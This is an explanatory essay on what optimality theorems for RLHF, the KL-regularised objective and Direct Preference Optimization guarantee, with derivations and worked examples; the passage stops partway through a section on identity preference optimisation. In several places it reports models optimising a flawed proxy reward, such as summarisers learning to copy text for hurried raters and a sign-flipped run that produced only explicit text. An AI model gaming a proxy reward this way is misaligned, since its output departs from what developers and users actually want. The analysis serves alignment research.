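# What Optimality Theorems for AI Alignment Objectives Do and Do Not Guarantee

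## What is being optimised, and what would safety require?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a piece of text. Developers first train it to predict text from the internet and other large collections, which gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge. But users don't come to it to predict web pages, so developers then train it to give answers that people judge helpful, truthful and harmless. This second stage is usually called alignment. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory by Gan, Ren and colleagues, describes reinforcement learning as the standard method. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever outputs earn a high score.

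Several alignment methods come with an optimality theorem, which is a proof that a certain model, or the outcome of a certain training procedure, does at least as well as any other on a stated mathematical objective. The theorem holds even if the objective is badly chosen. Its relevance to safety therefore depends on where the objective comes from and on the steps between that objective and the model people end up using.

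### From comparisons to a reward

Theorists treat the model as a policy π, a rule that, given a prompt x, assigns each response y a probability π(y | x). A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it (Liu, Fang and colleagues, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

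In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from human choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, developed the version for language models that later work follows. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The result serves as the reference policy, π_ref. Later training starts from this model and is penalised for moving the policy away from it. The contractors also ranked between four and nine responses at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the team fitted a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, they trained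 the policy to earn high numbers from the reward model on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the raters' views affected the policy in this stage only through the reward model.

A ranking can be split into pairs, so nine ranked responses give 36 pairs. A comparison dataset is a list of such pairs, each with its prompt x, the response the rater preferred (y_w, for winner) and the one they rejected (y_l). Comparisons are less informative than scores, but Ziegler and colleagues found that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores.

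Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies one. It posits a reward r behind each choice and sets

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic curve. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset. A pair contributes 0.13 to that average if the model scores the winner 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the loser 2 points higher.

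*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, one number captures them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and each comparison is independent of the rest. Real raters break these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points to people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and to annotators who want different things. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defends the model as a tractable likelihood without claiming that human values are scalar or logistic.

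The literature also uses the symbol r* for two different things. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the hidden reward that generated the raters' choices, which it calls the ground truth. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses it for what the developers want. Only the second should be called the true reward. The proxy reward is the score that training uses, and any difference between it and the true reward is reward misspecification. A reward model could recover the raters' hidden reward perfectly and still be only a proxy, because the raters may have rewarded something that the developers did not want.

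Even with perfect raters and unlimited data, Bradley–Terry comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every response to the prompt x leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Two responses with rewards of 3 and 1, for example, have the same gap as two with rewards of −7 and −9, so the predicted choices are the same. (The comparisons within a prompt also have to link up. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical condition for a fixed set of items, a strongly connected comparison graph, in which a chain of wins leads from any item to any other.) Ouyang and colleagues dealt with the arbitrary zero by shifting the reward model's output until the contractors' own answers averaged 0. That is a sensible convention, but it doesn't establish whether a response with a score of 0.5 is acceptable. If both responses to a prompt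 are dangerous, the less dangerous one wins the comparison, and the dataset records that win in the same way as a win by a safe response.

### The KL-regularised objective

Training the policy on the reward model alone would push it towards odd responses that happen to score well, so RLHF adds a penalty for moving away from π_ref. The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

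KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over all responses y.

The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference policy is the average of ln(new probability / reference probability) over responses drawn from the new policy, measured in nats. If a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each 50%, then a policy that gives A 90% and B 10% has a divergence of 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the 50–50 and 90–10 policies changes the divergence from 0.37 to 0.51 nats. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, any policy that produces it has an infinite divergence.

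The KL-regularised objective puts the two parts together:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))].

The objective is the average reward, over prompts x drawn from the training set and responses y drawn from the policy, minus β times the average divergence from the reference policy. The weight β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of divergence, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. In the two-response example, let A have reward 1, B have reward 0, and β be 0.5. Staying at the 50–50 reference policy scores 0.5. Always answering A scores 1 minus a penalty of 0.35, which is 0.65. The 90–10 policy scores higher than either, at about 0.72. Exactly one policy, the optimum π*, achieves the highest possible score, and it has a closed formula.

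Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some randomness in the policy, and it keeps the policy's output close to the text the reward model was trained on. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, since raters judged the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent.

Adding the constant c(x) to the reward changes J by the same amount for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma. But without knowing c(x), we can't tell whether the responses are good enough in absolute terms.

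### From intention to behaviour

Between "this is what we want" and "the deployed model does it" lies a chain:

intended outcome → rater judgement → learned reward → optimum of that reward → trained policy → behaviour in deployment

Other papers divide the distance into fewer steps. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses Ortega and Maini's distinction between the ideal specification, which the designer had in mind, and the design specification, which the designer implemented. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds a revealed objective, which best describes what the system ends up doing. The longer chain helps here because each step can fail separately and an optimality theorem covers only one of them.

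Rater judgement can depart from the intended outcome even when everyone acts in good faith. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, raters preferred the trained model's summaries of online forum posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time on those posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Copying keeps a summary accurate and quick to check, which may be why hurried raters liked it. The team concluded that the raters had judged a different notion of quality from the one it wanted the model to learn. For InstructGPT, the divergence was partly deliberate. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

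The next step is from judgement to learned reward. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose labels they were trained on, and 70% accurate for contractors held out of training. These accuracies are respectable given how often the contractors disagreed, but they do not separate noise in the labels from error in the reward. For a similar reason, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) separates the question of which reward a dataset yields from whether that reward is a good one to optimise.

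An optimality theorem covers the step from the learned reward to its optimum. Given a reward function, a reference policy and a β, it identifies the policy with the highest J. The proof doesn't depend on the reward function being the right one. In an accident at OpenAI, for example, a change to Ziegler and colleagues' code flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model sought the lowest ratings while staying close to natural language. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce only that, whatever the prompt. The run successfully optimised the reward it was given, and the researchers, who were asleep, discovered the problem only when training had finished. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the general point that a gap between the learned objective and the intended one remains even with no limit on the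 class of models or on computing power, and with the full population in place of a sample.

Whether training reaches the optimum is a matter of engineering. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that current algorithms are not guaranteed to find the optimal policy, so a correct reward can still produce a wrong result. Ziegler and colleagues saw runs with the same β but different random seeds end at quite different distances from the starting model, although the objective has a single optimum. Developers also change the objective. The model released as InstructGPT was trained to maximise J plus a term that rewarded predicting ordinary pretraining text, and a theorem about J alone does not describe the optimum of that sum.

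The last arrow leads to deployment, where users choose the prompts. J averages over the training prompts, which for InstructGPT were more than 96% English. Optimality on that average does not guarantee any minimum standard of behaviour on kinds of prompts that were rare or absent in training.

### Three kinds of claim

Rafailov and colleagues write that the standard RLHF objective "can be optimized exactly" with a simple classification loss. This is a claim that a method optimises its objective. The further claim that the resulting optimum has high true reward needs evidence about the raters and the reward model. A safety claim as such must put an upper limit on the rate of harmful behaviour, for example that fewer than one response in 100,000, on a described population of prompts, gives workable instructions for a weapon.

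High average true reward does not guarantee safety, because an average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose an excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a harmful one has a reward of −10. A policy that is excellent 999 times in 1,000 and harmful once averages 0.989, which is higher than the average of a policy that never does harm but whose answers all score 0.95. With enough information about the rewards, the average does limit how often harm can occur. If no response scores above 1 and every harmful one scores −10 or less, an average of 0.989 means that at most one response in 1,000 is harmful. But this calculation requires a reward threshold for harm, which Bradley–Terry comparisons do not provide. A designer could instead give harm an enormous negative weight, so that a good average implies a low rate of harm. Estimating the average would then require finding the rare harmful responses, which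 is the same work as counting them directly.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines assurance as the process of determining whether a system performs as expected. It distinguishes verification, which means checking whether the system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification meets the needs of users, developers or society. An optimality theorem can contribute only to verification.

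To judge theorems, we can use a narrower sense of assurance, meaning a conclusion whose premises somebody can check. Safety engineers present such conclusions in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, in which the developer argues that the system is safe enough for its intended setting. A safety case has four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Critics object that a poor one creates false confidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that in older safety-critical industries, the safety case stays with the system from first design to decommissioning. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that a reviewer has to ask both whether the argument is logically sound and how probable its conclusion is. A proof can settle whether a step is sound, but the probability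 of the conclusion still depends on the premises.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the earlier edition of the agenda, says that formal verification gives "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The guarantees from optimality theorems also depend on their assumptions. Both editions express hope for numerical bounds on risk like those engineers have for jet engines and nuclear reactors, and both conclude that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems will behave.

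Developers can check some of the premises needed to infer a harm rate from a theorem. They can estimate the KL divergence by sampling from the trained policy and comparing its log-probabilities with the reference policy's, and they can test the reward model on fresh comparisons. The premise that the proxy reward agrees with the true reward on the responses the optimum favours is much harder to check, because nobody observes the true reward and asking the raters again does not reveal it. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose labels had trained it. A good result shows that the model fits their ratings, but not that the ratings capture what the developers care about.

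## What is the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective?

The policy that maximises J gives each response its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove this in an appendix with a few lines of algebra. The proof assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution.

### The derivation

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective for that prompt is

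J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Since r(y) equals β · ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))].

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the numbers π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. Call their total Z and divide by it. With the prompt back in the notation, that gives

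π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J reaches its maximum, β ln Z, only at π*. This requires Z to be finite, which it is whenever the rewards have an upper limit. Because every distribution is allowed, the policy can be optimised separately for each prompt, and averaging over prompts doesn't change the solution. J covers only the training prompts, so Tang, Cohen and colleagues claim uniqueness only for those (*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, 2025).

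Computing π* exactly from the formula is impractical because Z is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 responses of 20 tokens. Developers therefore train a network to approximate π*.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses: A is correct, B is bland, C is flattering and false, and D is dangerous. The example uses β = 0.5 and the true rewards, listed below, so nothing is wrong with the objective.

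| Response | π_ref | Reward r | exp(r/β) | π_ref · exp(r/β) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 2 | 54.6 | 16.38 | 0.808 |
| B (bland) | 0.50 | 1 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.182 |
| C (flattering, false) | 0.19 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.009 |
| D (dangerous) | 0.01 | −3 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 | 0.000001 |

The products add up to Z = 20.26. Average reward rises from 1.07 under the reference policy to 1.80 under the optimal policy, and J rises from 1.07 to β ln Z = 1.504.

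Only A gains probability. Dividing the formula by π_ref shows that a response becomes more likely exactly when its reward is above β ln Z, which is 1.504 here. B is a tolerable answer with a reward of 1, but its probability falls from 50% to 18% because A is available and has a higher reward. If C and D were the only possible responses, C's probability would rise from 95% to 99.99%, even though C is false.

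Tang and colleagues point out that every response's reward minus β ln(π*/π_ref) equals the same constant, β ln Z. For A this is 2 − 0.496, and for D it is −3 + 4.504, both of which equal 1.504. At the optimum, therefore, shifting probability from one response to another cannot raise J.

### What a near miss is worth

Rearranging the last line of the derivation gives the shortfall of any other policy:

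J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Tang and colleagues prove this as a lemma and trace it to earlier work by O'Donoghue. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) contains a version for multi-step decisions that sums the divergences along the sequences the policy itself produces. In the example, the reference policy is 0.869 nats from π*, and half of that, 0.434, is the difference between 1.504 and 1.07.

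So a policy's shortfall on the objective is exactly proportional to its distance from the optimum. But a small shortfall does not guarantee that a policy is nearly as safe as π*. Suppose one policy always gives the correct answer, A, while a second follows π* 99% of the time and gives the dangerous answer, D, the other 1%, about as often as the reference policy did. The second policy scores higher on J, 1.464 against 1.398, because the first incurs a KL penalty of 0.60 for never giving the reference policy's other answers.

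A small enough shortfall does limit harm. In this example, any policy that gives D at least once in 100,000 answers must fall short by at least 0.000006. Ruling out that rate from the shortfall alone would require showing that J is less than 0.000006 below its maximum.

J and average reward can also rank policies differently. Always answering A earns an average reward of 2, more than the 1.80 earned by the policy that maximises J. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, warn that an algorithm whose accumulated shortfall on J is very small may still earn less reward than it could.

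### How much reward the optimum gains

How much better than the reference policy is π*, measured in reward? Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact answer. Take logarithms in the formula for π* and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β · ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z.

Averaging both sides over responses from π* gives β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + β ln Z. Averaging over responses from π_ref gives −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π*) + β ln Z. Subtract the second from the first, and Z cancels:

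gain in average reward = β · [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the example, the two divergences are 0.589 and 0.869 nats, which add up to 1.458. Half of that is 0.729, and adding it to 1.07 gives 1.80, which matches the direct calculation. Learning theorists already had a result of the same form. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) considers a method that picks models at random with exponential weights, and expresses the gap between its test error and training error as a symmetrised divergence divided by a constant.

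Neither divergence can be negative, so on every training prompt the optimal policy's average reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. This guarantee applies only to the average, and only to the reward that was optimised.

The identity has an awkward feature. To use it you need π*, which is the thing nobody has. Monteiro Paes and colleagues get round this by rewriting the gain as a covariance under the reference policy:

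gain in r′ = Cov(r′, exp(r/β) / Z), with responses drawn from π_ref.

The second quantity in the covariance is π*/π_ref, the factor by which each response's probability is multiplied: 2.69 for A, 0.36 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.0001 for D. The score r′ can be any score you want to track, and the gain is large when responses with high r′ become more likely. Using r itself as r′ gives 0.729 again, and using the true reward gives the change in true reward when training uses a proxy.

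The covariance can be estimated before any training by sampling from the reference policy and scoring the samples. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this on a summarisation task and on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were typically enough. Convergence was slower for small β, where a few high-reward samples dominate the estimate. This is because 1,000 samples will miss a response with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 about 90% of the time, and that response may make up most of π*'s output when β is small.

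### The square-root bound

Before this identity, theorists had an upper bound. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that for any policy with a finite divergence from the reference,

gain in average reward ≤ √(2σ² · KL(π ‖ π_ref)),

provided that rewards under the reference policy have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². No algorithm can beat this limit while the condition holds. If the tails are somewhat heavier, the limit gains an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

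The bound is loose in the example, where the true gain is 0.729. Mroueh's version for bounded rewards, which uses only the fact that no reward exceeds 3 in absolute value, allows a gain of up to 3.26. Setting σ² to the actual variance of the rewards, 0.645, the smallest value the condition could permit, still gives a bound of 0.87. No policy within 0.589 nats of the reference can gain more than 0.729, because it would then have a higher J than π*.

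Monteiro Paes and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their identity disproves the square-root relationship, which experimenters had also observed in training runs. If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution, both divergences equal σ²/(2β²), the gain is σ²/β, and the square-root bound holds with equality. For other distributions, the square-root formula is a good approximation when β is large and the policy moves only a little. With β = 2 in the four-response example, the gain is 0.267 and the formula, with σ² again set to the variance, gives 0.285. The identity adds the exact gain when the policy moves further or the rewards are not normal, but it holds only at the exact optimum, while Mroueh's bound covers every policy, including a badly trained one.

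### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and their product, suitably rescaled, is the posterior π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this is the right way to understand the objective.

The likelihood is the probability of a yes-or-no event that Korbak and colleagues introduce, roughly "this response is acceptable", and it equals the exponential of the reward. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so rewards must not exceed 0. We can ensure this by subtracting a constant from every reward, which leaves π* unchanged. In the example, subtracting 2 from each reward gives acceptance probabilities of 100% for A, 13.5% for B, 1.8% for C and 0.0045% for D. If we draw responses from the reference policy and accept each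 with its stated probability, about 37% are accepted, and these are distributed exactly as π*, so the optimum is the reference policy conditioned on acceptance.

Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, even if the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, which the penalty is meant to prevent, and distinguish it from reward misspecification. They think a language model should remain a model of a range of plausible texts, and even suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the problem.

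Korbak and colleagues also distinguish what they call modelling, which is choosing the target distribution, from inference, which is approximating it. The optimality theorem comes between these two steps in the chain from intention to behaviour.

The Bayesian reading can also make π* seem better justified than it is. A posterior is credible when the likelihood measures real evidence. But a reward model's output is not usually a calibrated log-probability that a response is acceptable, and developers pick β by trial and error. Halving β squares the likelihood, which amounts to counting the same evidence twice. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

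### No response drops to zero

Because an exponential is always positive, the optimal policy can produce any response that has a finite reward and that the reference policy can produce. The reference policy rules out very little, since language models ordinarily give every possible next token some probability. In the example, D falls from 1 answer in 100 to about 1 in 820,000, so a service that received a billion such prompts would still give the dangerous answer about 1,200 times. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this property as an advantage because it stops a policy from collapsing onto a handful of outputs, but it is a defect for a designer who wants certain outputs never to occur.

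Lowering β reduces the probability left on lower-reward responses. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower limit on the probability that the optimal policy assigns to the highest-reward response, using only that response's reference probability and its reward lead over the runner-up. For A, with a reference probability of 0.30 and a lead of 1, the limit is 76% at β = 0.5, and the actual probability is 80.8%. The limit exceeds 99% once β is below about 0.18. But lowering β concentrates the policy on the responses with the highest rewards, so the result depends more heavily on those rewards being right.

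Giving D a probability of exactly zero requires a different target distribution. Korbak and colleagues describe one, from earlier work by Khalifa and others, for a dialogue system that must never swear. It gives zero probability to every response containing a curse word and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Excluding D in the same way gives probabilities of 0.303, 0.505, 0.192 and 0. This is equivalent to giving D a reward of minus infinity, and it requires a test that recognises every dangerous response.

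### Optimal relative to what?

The designer supplies r, π_ref and β, and π* changes with each. In the example, raising β to 2 makes the bland answer the most likely, at 45.0% to A's 44.5%, while D appears about once in 820 answers. If β stays at 0.5 but the reference policy gives the correct answer only 0.3% of the time, with B taking up the difference, the optimum is bland 94% of the time and correct less than 3% of the time. Both cases use the true rewards. If a reward model overrated flattery, the same formula would raise the probability of C.

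The optimal policy depends most of all on the reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that, if the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written as β · ln(π/π_ref) for some policy π, up to a constant for each prompt. Conversely, any policy π that gives every response some probability is the unique optimum for the reward β · ln(π/π_ref), so calling a model optimal without naming the reward rules out almost nothing. For example, at β = 0.5, a policy that gives the dangerous answer 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time is exactly optimal if the reward is about 2.29 for the dangerous answer and about −1.70, −1.96 and −1.47 for the others.

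## When does Direct Preference Optimization reach that solution?

Every policy that gives each response some probability is optimal for the reward β · ln(π/π_ref). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this fact to skip the reward model and adjust the policy until that reward fits the raters' choices. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, showed that under certain premises it has the same optimum, π*, as reward-model training followed by perfect reinforcement learning. Their algebra is right, but none of the premises holds exactly in practice.

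### From the closed form to a loss

DPO avoids computing Z(x) by starting from the formula for π* solved for the reward, r(x, y) = β · ln [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · ln Z(x). Only the difference between two rewards matters in a comparison, and the term β ln Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β · ln [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β · ln [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)].

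In the four-response example, π* multiplies the probability of the correct answer, A, by 2.69 and that of the bland answer, B, by 0.364. With β = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 · ln 2.69 − 0.5 · ln 0.364, which equals 1, the true gap between their rewards.

Now replace π* with the policy in training. Its implicit reward for a response is β · ln(π/π_ref), and its margin m on a comparison is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. Putting the margin into the loss that reward models use gives the DPO loss:

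L(π) = −average of ln σ(m), where m = β · ln [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · ln [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities per pair and no sampling from the policy. Before training, π equals π_ref, so every margin m is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Each gradient step pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, weighted by σ(−m). The weight starts at one half, approaches 1 on pairs where the implicit reward strongly favors the loser, and approaches 0 on pairs with a large positive margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

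To see why π* minimizes the loss, suppose raters prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p and label the pair many times. The average loss on that pair is −p · ln σ(m) − (1 − p) · ln σ(−m), where m is now the margin of y₁ over y₂. This loss is lowest when σ(m) = p. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p is σ of the true reward gap, so the margin that minimizes the loss equals that gap. If chains of comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt, these margins determine every implicit reward up to a constant, and only π* has those implicit rewards.

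This argument depends on four conditions. Raters must choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The policy must be able to equal π*, which is called realisability. There must be enough labels to determine the choice probabilities on the connecting pairs. Finally, training must reach the minimum of the loss.

### If raters don't follow Bradley–Terry

DPO and reward-model training can have the same optimum even when the Bradley–Terry model fails, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. DPO fits the same logistic curve to the same choices but solves for the policy instead of the reward, so with unrestricted models both methods make the same mistake.

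Assuming the wrong curve can do more than rescale the rewards. Suppose raters' choices follow the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, A beats B 84.1% of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 97.7% of the time. Under the logistic curve, these rates correspond to reward gaps of 1.67, 1.67 and 3.76. But the first two gaps add up to 3.34, so no set of rewards fits all three pairs, and the fitted rewards depend on how often raters saw each pair.

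*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) drops the assumption of a known curve and lets the choice probability be any non-decreasing function of the reward gap. Changing the curve can then offset any rescaling of the rewards, so a given value of β has no fixed meaning. The designer instead sets a limit on the average divergence from π_ref. Kallus proves that the learned policy converges to the best one within that limit. He still assumes that the policy class contains this best policy, and that choices depend only on the difference between two hidden rewards, which rules out circular preferences.

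### If the network cannot represent π*

A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot set each probability independently. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the policy, among those the network can represent, whose implied choice probabilities are closest to the raters'. DPO measures closeness by summing the KL divergences for all pairs of responses, each weighted by how many times raters compared that pair. If the network can represent π*, every divergence can be zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, which pairs the policy gets wrong depends on the weights.

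Their smallest example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0 and a policy with a single parameter θ. The responses have probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Suppose the data contain 5 comparisons of the first response with the second, 5 of the second with the third, and 50 of the third with the first. DPO ends at θ = 0.40, with probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, so the best response is now the least likely and the average reward has fallen to 0.895.

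The result comes from the 50 comparisons in which the first response beats the third 73% of the time. This policy can reproduce that rate only by raising θ, which also lowers the second response's probability. The ten other comparisons pull θ the other way but are outnumbered. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO ends at θ = −0.43, and the average reward is 1.17. The raters' hidden reward is the same in both cases, the choice probabilities are exact, and the optimiser works correctly, so the results differ only because of how often each pair was labelled.

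Reward-model training avoids this particular failure if it learns the reward exactly and then finds the policy in the class with the highest J. The reference policy has zero KL penalty, so its J equals its average reward. The best policy in the class has at least as high a J, and its penalty cannot be negative, so its average reward is at least as high as the reference policy's.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset during training. The offsets may take only values that would not change the direction in which reward-model training first moves the parameters. In the three-response case, the first and second responses must therefore have equal offsets. The parameter θ then has to fit only the gap between those two, which is −1, while the offsets account for the third response. This gives θ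 = −0.5 and an average reward of 1.20, whatever the counts.

The proof for AuxDPO applies when β is large enough that the policy barely leaves its starting point. At β = 1, the value that reproduces the DPO figures above, the best policy in this class has θ close to −1 and an average reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO achieves less than half of the possible gain. But AuxDPO did better than DPO in tests on real models. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO.

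Reward-model training may not keep its advantage, because the reward model is also a network with limits. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods with unlimited data and exact optimisation. It scores each final policy by J under the raters' hidden reward.

| | Reward class contains the hidden reward | Reward class does not contain it |
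|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains π*** | Both methods reach π* | DPO reaches π*; reward-model training can fall short |
| **Policy class does not contain π*** | Reward-model training finds the best policy in the class; DPO can fall short | Either method can win |

In the bottom-right case, the two methods tie if the reward class is exactly the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons on responses from the current policy, can then beat both. But it cannot always make up for a policy class that is too small. Shi and colleagues construct a case with a correct reward class in which online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss approximate J.

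They also argue that a simple reward can require a complicated policy. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so it has to encode how each token affects the rewards of all the continuations the reference policy might write. In a two-token task whose reward depends on only a few of many features, they prove that a suitable reward-fitting method needs far fewer comparisons than DPO. However, developers often give the reward model less capacity than the policy. For example, InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, while its reward model had 6 billion.

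Their experiments used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with another trained model in place of the hidden reward. Reward-model training did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they weakened the reward model instead. DPO also did better when they restricted both, but the theory allows either result. A developer who knows only that both networks are imperfect can't tell from these theorems which method will get closer to π*.

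### If raters label each pair once

The derivation assumed that each choice probability p was known, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair. The observed frequency is then 100%, whatever the true probability, and the loss on the pair is −ln σ(m). This loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the margin m grows, from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. An infinite margin would give the loser zero probability relative to the winner.

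Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy when all the labels for a pair agree. Suppose raters would prefer y₁ to y₂ 80% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the reward gap is ln 4, or 1.39. At β = 0.5, the correct policy multiplies the reference odds of y₁ against y₂ by 4², or 16. If three raters label the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose y₁. If they do, DPO has no finite optimum for the pair at any positive β. A larger β only reduces the change in log-probability needed for a given margin.

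A reward model fitted perfectly to the same labels would also need infinite rewards. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute much of the robustness of ordinary RLHF to this underfitting, which DPO loses by dropping the reward model. Stopping training early is a substitute, but the resulting policy then depends on when training stops.

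Their own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the reward with a win rate: the probability that a rater prefers the response to one drawn from the distribution that supplied the data. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so perfect agreement among raters no longer produces an infinite target. The training loss for a labelled pair is

(ln [π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)] − ln [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] − 1/(2β))².

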